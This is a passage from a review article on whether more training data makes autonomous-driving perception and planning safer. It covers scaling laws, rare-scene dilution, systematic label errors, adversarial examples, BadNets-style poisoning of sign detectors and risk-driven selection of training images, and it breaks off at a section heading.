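Baniodeh and colleagues describe a model's training loss, the error that training tries to reduce, with the formula

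L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training examples, and E is the part of the loss that no model can remove. A, B, α and β are fitted constants. If D grows while N stays fixed, the last term shrinks towards zero but A/N^α remains, so the loss levels off. Waymo avoided much of this limit by increasing both N and D. For each tenfold increase in computation, the best model was about 4.3 times larger and trained on about 2.8 times as many examples.

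The open-loop results from Naumann and colleagues show such a floor. If the error with 16 hours of data is 1, their fitted curve is

error = 0.543 + 1.358 · hours^(−0.396)

At 8,192 hours the fitted curve gives an error of 0.581, only 7% above the floor of 0.543. A further 1% improvement would therefore take an estimated 4,000 or so more hours of driving, and a 5% improvement would take 273,000. Even these figures may be too low, because a curve fitted to sets of up to 2,048 hours implied that 4,793 hours would give the error that in fact took 8,192.

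An image network with 24.3 million parameters needed only about 3,000 hours of training data to match the best open-loop error of one with 11.2 million. Model size therefore explains a good part of the limit on open-loop performance, but not the closed-loop limit, because neither the larger image network nor a larger planning network got the car much past 1 km. In the study by Jeon and colleagues, the model with fewer parameters had fewer collisions.

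#### Learning from recordings

Naumann and colleagues attribute part of the plateau in their results to imitation itself. Human drivers mostly stay near the middle of the lane, so the recordings contain few views from near the edge. If the car drifts half a metre, the model receives a view it has rarely trained on, and its next error is likely to be larger. More recordings of good driving add few of these views. The researchers suggest adding examples of recovery, in which the car returns to the middle after nearly leaving the lane.

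The reinforcement-learning column in the table fits this explanation, since that model encounters the results of its own mistakes during training. But it had an advantage in the comparison, because it was trained and tested in the same simulator. Jeon and colleagues also gave it ten times as many training steps with 10,000 scenes as with 100, so its improvement isn't due to data alone. Waymo's models also learned by imitation, yet they improved. At each step they sampled 128 possible paths and chose one close to the others, which may have removed some of the erratic mistakes.

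Jeon and colleagues also examined their models' internal values by training a simple classifier to predict from them where a nearby vehicle would be a few seconds later. With more data, the imitation model got better at ignoring distant vehicles, but among the near ones it still didn't single out those that were approaching. Before a collision, the signal for the other vehicle became clear only in the last second. At 50 km/h a car covers 14 metres in that time, but the car in the first section's example needed 22 metres to stop.

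#### Filtering and metrics

Waymo removed duplicates from its data and selected valid, interesting and diverse scenes. Naumann and colleagues deliberately kept the same natural mix of roads, light and weather in every set, and 92% of their data is lane keeping, so their last 4,096 hours mostly added more of the same kinds of driving. Filtering could well matter, but neither team trained the same model on filtered and unfiltered data. Dimlioglu, Chang and colleagues (2026) provide indirect support in *Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems*. They used fitted growth curves to choose data and beat other selection methods on a driving-rule score with up to 80% less data.

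The teams also measured different things: a safety score, the distance before leaving the road, and a count that mixes collisions with progress. A single model could produce all three results. As it trained on more data, its progress might move closer to a human driver's, while each addition of data prevented slightly fewer new collisions than the last, and it might still drift off the road after a kilometre.

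Path error is an unreliable guide to collisions. *CriticalScenes* (2026) adapted a driving model called SparseDrive with generated scenes of dangerous encounters. The model's collision rate in simulated crash tests fell from 52.7% to 28.2%, although its open-loop error (path error on recordings) rose. The adapted model could also choose from 27 typical paths instead of 18, but that change alone raised the collision rate to 57.0%, so the new training data must account for the improvement. A second model, UniAD, improved greatly on recordings, but its collision rate only fell from 66.7% to 65.2%. More training can also make a model less safe. In *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), open-loop training doubled one model's pedestrian collisions in simulation.

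The different metrics are probably the largest reason for the conflict, since the results may not conflict on collisions alone. Waymo could resolve much of the conflict by publishing collision counts separately for models of the same size trained on different amounts of data.

### Growing the training set of a detector

A path planner is an imperfect stand-in for a perception system. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *STELLAR*. They trained Waymo detectors with 25 million to 483 million parameters on up to 51 million examples from lidar, radar and cameras. More data lowered the detection loss at every model size, but by less each time.

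Li and colleagues blame the labels and the redundancy of ordinary driving recordings. People labelled only part of the data, and a model trained on that part labelled the rest. The detector trained only on automatic labels with a confidence of at least 0.3, so it could not learn from pedestrians the labelling model had missed. If the labelling model tends to miss people in the dark, adding more night recordings with its labels will do little to help the detector find them.

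These results are evidence that adding data improves accuracy, with diminishing returns. They don't establish whether it improves safety, because the loss, like recall, is an average over all objects.

### Adding rare scenes instead of more of everything

If most new data repeats the old, a few rare scenes might help more than many ordinary ones. Zheng and colleagues tested this by changing the mix of scenes in a training set while keeping its size fixed. They chose two scene types, out of 23, on which the model did badly. Judging by the labels, one is a lane change towards a side road and the other is a merge from a side road onto a main road.

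| Scene type | Demonstrations of this type | Open-loop error | Reported change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane change towards a side road | 4,972 | 0.788 | – |
| | 7,218 | 0.711 | −9.7% |
| | 21,836 | 0.529 | −32.9% |
| Side road onto a main road | 643 | 0.786 | – |
| | 1,485 | 0.653 | −16.9% |
| | 2,569 | 0.593 | −22.8% |

Zheng and colleagues describe the two increases as doubling and quadrupling, but the first was 1.5-fold for one type and 2.3-fold for the other. The second was about fourfold for both. The errors in the last row also give a fall of 24.6%, not 22.8%.

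The effect is large for so few recordings. Under the power law for the whole dataset, cutting error by 9.7% takes 1.7 times as much data, or about 1.4 million demonstrations on top of 2 million. Error on the first scene type fell by the same percentage with 2,246 more demonstrations of that type. This comparison assumes that error on that scene type would otherwise have followed the general curve, which may not be true of a type chosen for its poor results.

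But all of these figures are open-loop errors. They show that the model's path came closer to the human driver's, and given the results from *CriticalScenes*, it would be rash to infer that collisions fell. To find out, Zheng and colleagues would have to run the retrained models through many merges in simulation. Because the training set stayed the same size, they would also need to check the scene types that now have fewer examples.

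Another of their experiments suggests that more data helps. They removed two scene types from training, driving around an obstacle on a highway and waiting to turn, and then tested the model on them. With 50,000 demonstrations of the other 21 types, the model did much worse on the missing types than on similar scenes. With 2 million, the gap was much smaller, and the model's error on highway obstacles was lower than on some types it had trained on. The model could apparently combine fast driving from some recordings with slow manoeuvres around obstacles from others. Ordinary data may therefore help with rare scenes that consist of familiar parts, though this result is also open-loop.

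### Why a rare case can need so many examples

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail*, give a mathematical reason why performance on rare cases improves slowly. Both lead Mobileye, which sells an alternative to end-to-end driving, and their essay ends with a link to the company's way around the problem, but the derivation is short enough for readers to check.

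A network learns in steps. In each step it processes an example and shifts its parameters slightly towards the label. Suppose that a rare case makes up a fraction p of the examples, and that learning it requires a shift in one particular direction. Over T steps the case appears about pT times and pushes the same way each time, so

signal ≈ pT

In the other steps, the network processes mostly common cases. The argument assumes that a common case has two equally correct answers and that the recording shows one of them at random. A driver behind a slow lorry, for example, may stay there or overtake. A network that gives each answer 50% is already right, but every recording still pushes it towards whichever answer that driver chose. These pushes cancel on average, yet they don't cancel exactly. As in a random walk, the distance from the starting point grows with the square root of the number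 of steps. The pushes are also spread over d directions, where d is the number of dimensions of the input, so the part that disturbs the rare case is

noise ≈ √(T/d)

The network learns the rare case reliably only if the signal is at least about as large as the noise:

pT / √(T/d) = p√(Td) ≥ 1, so T ≥ 1/(d·p²)

With d = 1,000, a case that makes up one example in 100,000 needs about 10 million steps, during which it appears 100 times. A case ten times rarer needs a billion steps, a hundred times as many, and appears 1,000 times. One factor of ten comes from the longer wait between appearances. The other comes from the noise that builds up during that wait, which the network needs ten times as many appearances to overcome.

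Driving has a long tail of such cases. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua assume that the r-th most common rare case has a frequency proportional to r^(−β), with β above 1. If ε is the share of examples that the network has not yet learned, the number of steps becomes

T ≥ 1/(d·ε^k), where k = 2β/(β − 1)

Halving ε takes 16 times as many steps when β = 2 (k = 4) and 1,024 times as many when β = 1.25 (k = 10). The result depends heavily on β, and the essay includes no measurement of β for driving.

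The argument fits driving decisions much better than object labels. A car 20 metres ahead has only one correct label, and once a detector is sure of it, another such image hardly changes the detector. If only a fraction a of the common examples had ambiguous labels, the same derivation would give about a/(d·p²) steps. With a = 1%, the one-in-100,000 case would need only 100,000 steps, about as long as that case takes to appear once. Some perception labels are still ambiguous, for instance where a van half hides a pedestrian or where annotators disagree about the edge of a box, so some noise would remain.

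The derivation also has a gap, because it assumes that common examples keep disturbing the parameters that handle rare ones. But in the ideal network the essay constructs, the units for rare cases are off whenever a common example comes in, and a unit of this type isn't updated while it is off. The noise should therefore fade as training approaches that solution. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua conjecture, but don't prove, that deeper networks do even worse than their formula predicts.

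If the formula does hold, changing the mix of training examples is better than adding more of everything. The number of steps required depends on the rare case's share of the training examples, not its share of real driving, and doubling its share of the examples cuts the steps to a quarter. A team can raise the share by collecting more rare scenes or by repeating the ones it has. Repeating them is cheaper, but a network that trains repeatedly on the same 643 merges may memorise them without getting better at merging elsewhere.

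## How added images can make a system less safe

Suppose a team has 10,000 training images, 100 of which show cyclists at night, and adds 90,000 ordinary daytime images. The share of images showing night cyclists falls from 1% to 0.1%. If training runs for the same number of steps as before, the network processes each of those 100 images a tenth as often. Training for ten times as many steps would make up for that, but by Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's formula the signal from the night cyclists would still be about three times weaker relative to the noise. The detector may therefore miss more cyclists in the dark than it did before the team added the images.

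Added images can also introduce misleading cues and wrong labels, and an attacker can plant images that make the network fail when they choose. Even if accuracy rises, an attacker may still be able to fool the network easily with small changes to a picture.

### Dilution of rare scenes

Dilution does the most damage when a network is too small to fit every kind of scene. An extreme case is a distance estimator that can learn only one number, a percentage correction that it applies to every image. Suppose its raw estimates need raising by 10% in daylight and lowering by 10% at night. Minimizing mean squared error in training sets the correction to the average of +10% and −10%, weighted by the share of day and night images.

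| Share of night images | Correction | Error by day | Error at night |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 10% too near | 10% too far |
| 10% | +8% | 2% too near | 18% too far |

If 90% of driving is in daylight, the average error falls from 10% to 3.6% of the raw estimate, but the error at night nearly doubles, in the direction that delays braking.

Real networks have millions of parameters and can treat day and night separately, so the problem should be much smaller for them. A larger network reduces it further but needs more memory and computing time. Both are very limited in a vehicle, as Sämann, Schlicht and Hüger (2020) point out in *Strategy to Increase the Safety of a DNN-based Perception for HAD Systems*.

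The cheaper remedy is to give rare classes more weight in training, often until every class counts equally. Sämann and colleagues, at Volkswagen and the car-parts maker Valeo, warn that this balancing gives the best benchmark results but is not necessarily safer. They cite earlier work on cost-based decisions and report no measurements of their own, but simple arithmetic supports their warning. For an ideal network, balancing a class that makes up 1% of the examples against the other 99% is equivalent to treating a miss as 99 times as bad as a false alarm. For a class that makes up 0.1%, the ratio is 999. If pedestrians make up 1% of the examples and traffic cones 0.1%, balancing makes a missed cone count about ten times as much as a missed pedestrian.

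Weights based on harm avoid this. Sämann and colleagues, for example, describe a training objective that favours recognising pedestrians along the driving path. But a higher weight on pedestrians also makes the system detect more pedestrians who aren't there, which causes more needless braking. A team also can't raise the weight of a rare kind of scene it hasn't identified.

### False cues from a new source

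Suppose a team has recordings from city cars, and 20% of the images show a pedestrian. The team adds recordings from a motorway fleet with a different camera, and only 2% of those images show one. Suppose also that a faint shape that could be a person or a post is four times as common in images with a pedestrian as in images without one. When such a shape appears, a network that recognises the camera should give a 50% probability of a pedestrian for the city camera and 8% for the motorway camera. Both probabilities are right for the recordings, but the second is dangerously low when a car with the motorway camera drives into a town.

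Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *When More is Less*, measured this effect in chest X-rays. They used four public collections of 100,000 to 243,000 images each and treated each collection as a hospital. For each of nine diagnostic labels, they trained one network on one hospital's images and another on those images plus a second hospital's, then tested both networks on both hospitals. They divided the test images into four groups, by hospital and by whether the patient had the disease, and reported accuracy for the worst group.

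Adding images from a second hospital lowered accuracy on the worst-performing group in 47 of 108 cases, even though the test included that hospital. An earlier X-ray study had found that training on two sources raised average accuracy, but the average can rise while accuracy falls for one group.

The hospital is a useful cue for predicting disease because disease rates differ between collections. Pneumonia appears in 6.8% of the images in one collection and 1.3% in another. The hospital is also easy to recognise. A network given only a patch of 8 × 8 pixels from the centre of an X-ray could tell with 99.6% accuracy which of two pairs of collections the image came from. In 37 of the 47 cases with a loss, accuracy rose for patients who would be classified correctly from the hospital alone and fell for the others, as one would expect if the network was using the cue.

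But some of the loss may have occurred because the added images reduced the share of sick patients in the training data. The median worst-group accuracy was only 16% for pneumonia and 36% for an enlarged heart, compared with 50% for random guessing. The networks evidently classified most patients in some groups the same way, probably as healthy. Adding a hospital with few sick patients could strengthen that tendency even if the networks didn't use the cue, and for most diseases the losses were larger when the disease was rarer in the added hospital. A different decision threshold might have recovered part of the loss. The network was also a 2017 design, so the 43% figure is not an estimate for current models.

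The usual remedy is to discard healthy images from the hospital with the lower disease rate until the two rates match. The table shows how often adding a second hospital's images lowered worst-group accuracy, with and without this balancing.

| Size of the two-hospital training set | Unbalanced | Balanced |
|---|---|---|
| All available images | 43% | 27% |
| Same size as the single-hospital set | 51% | 16% |

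Balancing helps, but it leaves less data for training. Of the 61 cases where adding the second hospital's data had helped, balancing made the result worse in 26. It improved nearly all of the 47 cases where adding that data had done harm, but 14 of those combinations still did no better than a single hospital's data.

A team building a driving system would have more to balance than one disease rate. It could match the share of pedestrians between two cameras, but the recordings may also differ in country, weather and type of road, and matching all of these would leave few images. The team also can't balance a cue it doesn't know about. In Gauerhof's article for the University of York, a detector mistakes trees for pedestrians, and after the engineers add more images of trees, they discover another false pattern.

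### Systematic label errors

More data averages out random label errors but not consistent ones. If annotators mark the near side of a vehicle with a random error of 0.5 metres, the average over 100 similar vehicles is off by only about 0.05 metres. But if they also tend to place it 0.3 metres too far away, the network will learn the same error even from a million labels.

Adding images can make a system less safe when labels are missing. Suppose annotators mark only 40% of the pedestrians who are half hidden by parked cars, and the network learns to detect such pedestrians only if most of its examples of them are labeled. With 11 examples, the chance of that is 25%. With 1,001, it is practically zero. If the same annotators label the test set, the test may not reveal the loss, because detecting an unmarked pedestrian counts as a false positive, and learning to ignore half-hidden pedestrians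 therefore improves the network's precision.

In *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving*, Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues (2025) warn that systematic errors or omissions may prevent even large datasets from making driver assistance more reliable, but they don't measure the effect. In *STELLAR*, Li and colleagues suspected this effect in the Waymo detectors, for which another model had produced many of the labels, but they did not isolate it.

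In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained image classifiers on 5 million to 100 million computer-generated pictures of varying quality. They fitted the loss formula that Baniodeh and colleagues used for driving, but let B and E depend on picture quality. E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, so it sets a limit that more pictures of the same quality can't lower. Extra pictures also helped less when their quality was poor. With ten times the computation, it was best to use 1.9 times as many pictures and a network 5.4 times larger for the worst pictures, compared with 2.7 times as many pictures and a network 3.6 times larger for good ones. The flaws were in the pictures, not the labels, so this is only an analogy, but a biased label should set a limit in much the same way.

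A team can fix this by correcting the labels. Abbaspour and colleagues describe a cycle in which the production system flags wrong predictions and suspicious labels, annotators relabel those images, and the team retrains the network. But if the network has learned to repeat the annotators' omission, its predictions will match their labels, and comparing the two won't reveal the error. The team needs independent evidence, such as lidar data or later images from the same recording, taken after the pedestrian has stepped out from behind the car. Abbaspour and colleagues also consider expert checks critical for hidden road users and bad weather, where automatic labels are hardest to trust.

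### Accuracy without resistance to attack

An attacker can make a network misclassify an image by changing each pixel by an amount too small to notice. The altered image is called an adversarial example. Sämann and colleagues note that an adversarial pattern can also be a sticker on an object or on the camera lens. A training set large enough to make a network highly accurate on ordinary images can still be far too small to make it resist such attacks.

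Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues gave a mathematical reason in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018). A simple version of their model has two classes and d features, which for an image are its brightness values. Each feature averages +1 in the first class and −1 in the second, and varies randomly around that average with standard deviation σ. The learner flips the signs of the examples from the second class, averages all n examples, and uses the result as its weights. To classify a new image, it multiplies each feature by its weight and adds the products. A positive total means the first class.

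The noise makes each weight wrong by about σ/√n. On an ordinary image these errors mostly cancel over the d features, so a single example can be enough to learn from. An attacker who can shift every feature by ε will push each one against its weight, and then the errors add up instead. An ordinary image of the first class has a total of about d. When the weights are mostly noise, the attack lowers that total by about

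0.8 · ε · d · σ/√n

The classifier withstands the attack on a typical image only if this is less than d, so n must be more than about 0.64 · ε²σ². One training example is enough to classify ordinary images if σ² is at most a constant times √d. When σ² is at that limit, resisting the attack takes a number of examples proportional to ε²√d. Schmidt and colleagues proved that no learning method can reduce this number by more than a factor of about log d.

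A two-megapixel colour image has about 6 million brightness values, and the square root of that is about 2,400. This number is a poor guide to real images because neighbouring pixels resemble each other, and the number of extra examples needed also depends on the data. In a second model, where every feature is either black or white, rounding each feature back to one or the other removes the attack's effect and the need for extra examples.

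Schmidt and colleagues also tested a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes. It correctly classified about 87% of the ordinary test images but only 47% of the attacked ones, even though it correctly classified nearly all the attacked training images. These figures are from 2018, and later networks do much better.

#### When extra data hurts a hardened network

That network had gone through adversarial training, which changes each training image in the most damaging way it can find within a limit and trains the network on the changed version. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (Min, Chen and Karbasi, 2020) shows that more data can make such a model worse on ordinary images.

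Their simplest case has N positions along a horizontal line. At each position there is one point of class A at a small distance μ above the line and one point of class B at the same distance below it. The learner draws a boundary, which stays on the line unless a training example forces it to move. With no examples at all, the boundary separates the classes perfectly. Now suppose that the attacker can move any point by more than 2μ. To protect a training example of class A, the learner has to push the boundary down so far that it passes the class B point below, which is then on the wrong side. Every position in the training set therefore costs one of its two points, and the expected error on unaltered points after n examples is

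½ · [1 − (1 − 1/N)^n]

The error with ten positions is 5% after one example, 33% after ten and nearly 50% after fifty. But this attacker can turn a point of one class into a point of the other, which no classifier could withstand. Real attacks of this kind are much weaker, since people can usually still recognise the object.

Min and colleagues also claim that, for medium-strength attacks in another simple model, the error falls, rises and falls again as the amount of data grows. Their proof looks doubtful. Suppose a feature averages 0.5, the attacker can shift it by 1, and the learner can choose any weight w between −1 and 1. Adversarial training should then maximise 0.5w − |w|. Their formula gives w = −1, which scores −1.5, but w = 0 scores 0. With the correct weight, more data raises the error in this model only when the attack is stronger than the signal. A simulation that counts misclassified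 points without using their formula does show the error rising and then falling, so the effect may still exist in other settings.

#### What later work found

In experiments with real images, more data has mostly helped, provided the network also trains on attacks. In *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019), adding 500,000 unlabelled images raised accuracy on ordinary images by only 0.4 percentage points, but adversarial training with them improved resistance at every attack strength tested. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) reports that unlabelled images gave over 95% of the improvement that the same number of labelled images would have. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) cites results in which unlabelled images raised accuracy on both ordinary and attacked images, the opposite of what happens in Min and colleagues' simplest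 case.

The gains take a lot of computation, though, since each step of adversarial training needs about nine times as much as an ordinary step. Bartoldson and colleagues reached 74% accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images by training with 300 million generated images, while the best networks get nearly 100% of the ordinary images right. They predict that accuracy under attack will level off near 90%, and that matching human accuracy would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the top chips of 2024. Part of the remaining gap comes from wrong labels. From a small test with people, they estimated that the attack changes about 10% of the images so much that the original label no longer fits.

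The leading method in 2026 still uses generated images. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) improved on it by also using the image generator's internal values as a training signal. The paper describes a known problem with adversarial training, in which resistance to attack on test images declines as training continues. Accuracy on ordinary images stays stable, so a team that tracks only that accuracy would not notice the decline.

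In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 existing networks on images visibly altered with masks, noise and changes of style. The networks had been trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images. The share of successful attacks was 3.2 percentage points lower with ten times as much training data, and 13.4 points lower with ten times as many parameters. Larger networks also tended to have more training data, so these figures don't separate the effect of data from the effect of size. The most resistant network, DINOv2-G, was trained on a carefully selected set of images about 155 times smaller than the one used for the next most resistant networks.

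Adversarial training also protects mainly against the kinds of image changes used in the training. When Zimmerli and colleagues trained a network on images with geometric masks, it became robust to masks of other shapes but not of other colours. All of these experiments measured how well networks classify images, so they can't show how often an attack would stop a car from braking.

### Poisoned images

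An attacker who can add images to the training set can make a perception system less safe. In *BadNets* (2017), researchers added falsely labeled images of traffic signs with a small sticker on them to a sign detector's training data. The detector worked almost normally on signs without the sticker, but it usually identified stop signs with the sticker as speed limit signs.

| Sticker in the planted images | Accuracy, all ordinary signs | Accuracy, ordinary speed-limit signs | Stickered stop signs read as speed limits |
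|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 88.3% | – |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

The flower images raise average accuracy by 0.2 percentage points, so a team that judges images by average accuracy would have reason to keep them. But they make the system much less safe if anyone puts a flower sticker on a stop sign. The researchers also stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office, and the detector classified the sign as a speed limit sign with 95% confidence.

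The experiment is nearly a decade old and used 8,612 images and three types of sign, so its percentages don't carry over to current detectors. Ordinary testing still fails for the same reason, which is that a test set without the sticker can't show what the sticker does. Accuracy on speed-limit signs fell by 4 to 12 points in the experiment, so scores for each class would have hinted at the problem, but a team might easily blame that drop on chance or on the mix of images.

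Retraining on clean images doesn't reliably remove the fault. The researchers retrained a poisoned network's final layers on clean Swedish signs and compared it with a network that had never been poisoned. The poisoned network was slightly more accurate on ordinary Swedish signs (74.9% against 72.7%) but less accurate on signs with a sticker (61.6% against 70.2%). A team that starts from someone else's network can therefore inherit a fault without receiving a poisoned image.

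Checking labels by hand can expose this attack, because a person can tell a stop sign from a speed limit sign. But if one image in 1,000 is poisoned, a random check of 300 images has only a 26% chance of including a poisoned one, and a 95% chance requires checking about 3,000. If a team knows who supplied and labelled each image, it can focus its checks on the sources it trusts least, though a trusted supplier may have been attacked too. Inspecting the network itself is harder. The researchers found groups of artificial neurons that became active only when the sticker was present, but they did so by comparing images with and without the sticker, and a defender doesn't know what the sticker looks like.

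## Choosing images by the collision risk of a missed detection

Diluted, misleading or poisoned images can raise average accuracy while making a machine less safe, so a team needs to choose images by something other than average accuracy. In *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems*, Corso, Katz and colleagues (2022) calculate how much a perception error would raise the risk of an accident in each situation, then generate training images of the situations where it would raise the risk most. In a test on a simulated aircraft, near collisions fell by 33%, although the detector's recall hardly changed (0.39 instead of 0.38).

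### What an error costs

The aircraft carries a camera, and a detector searches the images for other aircraft, called intruders. The controller commands the aircraft to climb, descend or carry on based on the state s, which consists of the intruder's relative altitude and vertical speed, the time until the two aircraft would meet, and the previous command. Once the detector has found an intruder, the aircraft queries the intruder for this information. The only dangerous perception error is therefore a missed detection, so the error ε is 1 if the detector misses the intruder and 0 if it doesn't.

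Corso and colleagues model the encounter as a Markov decision process, a standard model in which each action changes the state, partly at random, and may incur a penalty. The actions here are perception errors instead of the usual controller commands, and the controller's rules are part of the environment that responds to them. An error model gives the probability of each error in each state. For the aircraft, they fitted this model to an ordinary detector's results on 10,000 simulated images.

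Let Z(s, ε) be the total future cost if error ε occurs now and later errors follow the error model. Z is random, so the risk function ρ summarises it in one number. The obvious choice is the mean, but the error model describes the old detector, and the retrained one will make different errors. To be cautious, Corso and colleagues use conditional value at risk, which averages only the worst outcomes:

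ρ(s, ε) = mean of Z(s, ε) over the worst 1 − α share of its outcomes

With α = 0, this is the ordinary mean. With α = 0.8, it is the mean of the worst fifth of outcomes, and as α approaches 1, it approaches the worst outcome. A program computes the risk backwards in time, starting when the aircraft meet, where the cost is known, and then working out the risk one second earlier, two seconds earlier and so on.

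### Where an error matters most

The sampling weight of a state is the difference in risk between the worst possible error and no error:

w(s) = max over ε of ρ(s, ε) − ρ(s, 0)

A state can be very dangerous and still have a weight of zero, if the accident will happen whether or not the perception system is right. Suppose two aircraft fly towards each other at the same altitude, and only one can manoeuvre to avoid the other. It has to climb 50 metres before they meet, which takes about 7 seconds at 8 m/s. This aircraft takes one image a second and has a 40% chance of detecting the other aircraft in each image. After the first detection, it climbs continuously. A near collision has a loss of 1 and a safe pass has a loss of 0.

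| Time left | Risk if detected now | Risk if missed now (α = 0) | Weight (α = 0) | Weight (α = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 s | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 s | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1 |
| 10 s | 0 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 1 |
| 15 s | 0 | 0.017 | 0.017 | 0.08 |
| 20 s | 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.007 |

With 5 seconds left, the aircraft can't climb far enough, so detecting the intruder makes no difference. With 7 seconds left, it has just enough time to climb, so a miss is fatal. With 15 seconds left, a miss matters little because the detector has eight more chances to find the intruder. Raising α means assuming worse luck with the later images, which gives the earlier ones more weight.

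The penalty in the actual aircraft study is more gradual. It is 150 minus the vertical separation in metres when the aircraft meet, so a late detection that adds 20 metres of separation still reduces the penalty.

To build a training set, Corso and colleagues draw states at random, keep each one with a probability proportional to its weight, and render an image of each state they keep. In their example, the aircraft approach each other at roughly 100 m/s, so the most valuable images show an intruder between 700 metres and 1 km away. A criticality score based on distance alone would favour images of much closer intruders.

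The weight doesn't account for how often a state occurs. Because it is always based on the worst error, it also doesn't account for how likely the detector is to fail in that state. A state in which a miss would be fatal gets the same weight whether the detector misses 60% of intruders in it or almost none, but more images will help much less in the second case. Multiplying the weight by the probability of the state and the probability of failure in it would probably bring it closer to an image's safety value, though Corso and colleagues didn't test this.

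### Balancing a pendulum with 50 training examples

The first experiment uses a pendulum that a motor has to balance upright. A network estimates the angle and speed from two consecutive images, and the controller sets the motor's torque. A run fails if the pendulum tilts by more than 45 degrees. The controller never fails with perfect perception, so every failure comes from a perception error.

The network had only 50 training examples. Uniform sampling takes some of them from states in which the pendulum is already leaning so far and falling so fast that the motor is too weak to save it. Risk-driven sampling mostly avoids those states. Corso and colleagues repeated the training five times with each method and ran each network 100 times, for up to 500 steps (25 seconds). With uniform sampling, the mean time to failure was 152 steps (standard error 89). With risk-driven sampling, the pendulum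 stayed up for the full 500 steps in all trials.

That perfect score is the best of five, one for each value of α tested. The other four were 273, 334, 404 and 438 steps. The average of all five is 390, more than twice the baseline, so a lucky choice of α can't explain the whole gain. But results varied widely between training runs, so the advantage of the weakest settings could easily be due to chance.

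Performance dropped when α was too high, probably because the method became too pessimistic. If every later estimate is as bad as possible, the pendulum will fall even when the current estimate is right. No state then gets much weight, and the method no longer distinguishes useful images from useless ones.

### Fewer near collisions with the same recall

In the aircraft experiment, Corso and colleagues trained detectors in four ways, three times each, always on 10,000 images from a flight simulator. They tested the detectors in 1,000 simulated encounters that would all end in a near collision without evasive action. A near collision means the aircraft come within 50 metres vertically and 100 metres horizontally at the same time.

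| Training method | Near collisions, compared with baseline | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, uniform images | – | 0.78 | 0.38 |
| Risk-sensitive loss, uniform images | slightly fewer | 0.82 | 0.37 |
| Risk-driven images | 33% fewer | 0.77 | 0.39 |
| Risk-driven images and risk-sensitive loss | 37% fewer | 0.79 | 0.39 |

The risk-driven images had practically no advantage in recall, yet they prevented a third of the near collisions. The number of images can't explain this, because all the training sets were the same size. Nor did the detector simply report more aircraft everywhere, since that would have lowered its precision. However, the images used to measure precision all contained an intruder, so they couldn't reveal false alarms in an empty sky. With three training runs per method, the difference between 33% and 37% is weak evidence that the risk-sensitive loss added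 anything.

A more serious flaw in the comparison is that the baseline images show the intruder at any orientation, while the risk-driven images show only nearly head-on approaches. The test encounters have the same range of headings as the risk-driven images. Part of the 33% may therefore come from training on images that resemble the test rather than from the risk weighting. To separate the two effects, Corso and colleagues would need a third training set of head-on approaches drawn at random, without risk weighting.

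### Reweighting existing images

A team can also use the risk function without choosing new images. The risk-sensitive loss in the table adds the risk of the network's error to the usual training loss L:

risk-sensitive loss = L + λ · ρ(s, error)

where λ sets how much the risk counts. Suppose the pendulum leans 0.2 radians to the right. If the network reports 0.4, the controller still pushes in the correct direction. If it reports 0, the controller doesn't push at all. Mean squared error penalises both mistakes equally, but the risk term penalises the second one more. In a test with 10,000 noisy images, this raised the mean time to failure from 234 to 492 steps, and three other values of α did almost as well.

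The training objective of Liao and colleagues also depends on the direction of the error, because it penalises a box more for leaving out the near end of a vehicle than the far end. In its simplest form, it weights each point on a vehicle by the distance to the vehicle's centre divided by the distance to that point. For a truck centred 10 metres away, the near end at 7 metres gets a weight of 1.43 and the far end at 13 metres gets 0.77.

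#### A loss for critical pedestrians

Lyssenko, Pimplikar and colleagues (2024), in *A Safety-Adapted Loss for Pedestrian Detection in Automated Driving*, give each pedestrian in the training images a criticality κ between 0 and 1. It depends on how close the pedestrian is and how soon they could meet the car if both moved in the worst possible way. If the network gives a pedestrian the probability p, then, apart from a constant factor,

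ordinary focal loss = −(1 − p)² · log p

safety-adapted loss = −(1 − p)^(2 − κ) · log p

The focal loss is a standard objective that gives less weight to objects the network already recognises. The adapted version lowers the weight less for critical pedestrians.

Lyssenko and colleagues fine-tuned two detectors on nuScenes with a new loss and counted a pedestrian as critical if they were within 20 metres and could meet the car within 1.7 seconds. Recall for these pedestrians rose from 88.1% to 90.6% with one detector and from 91.8% to 95.0% with the other, while average precision barely fell. But the validation set has only 159 critical pedestrians, so the gains are four and five pedestrians. Even if the new loss caused no new misses, gains this small would not be statistically significant. Training with a criticality based on distance alone gave the same recall for critical pedestrians,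 but lower precision. The study did not include a closed-loop test.

The formula also helps least with the pedestrians a detector is most likely to miss. With κ = 1, the loss is ten times the ordinary one for a pedestrian to which the network assigns a probability of 90%, but only 1.1 times for one at 10%. At 10%, the gradient, which determines how strongly an example changes the network, is 8% smaller than with the ordinary loss. The new loss should therefore help mainly with borderline detections.

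The critical zone may begin too close to the car for it to stop in time. A car travelling at 30 mph, the speed limit in the study, needs about 20 metres to stop if it brakes at 6 m/s² after a 0.4-second delay. Detecting a pedestrian 10 metres ahead would reduce the speed of the collision but not prevent it. A weight like that of Corso and colleagues, but based on collision risk, would favour pedestrians slightly further away.

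#### Training from safety rules

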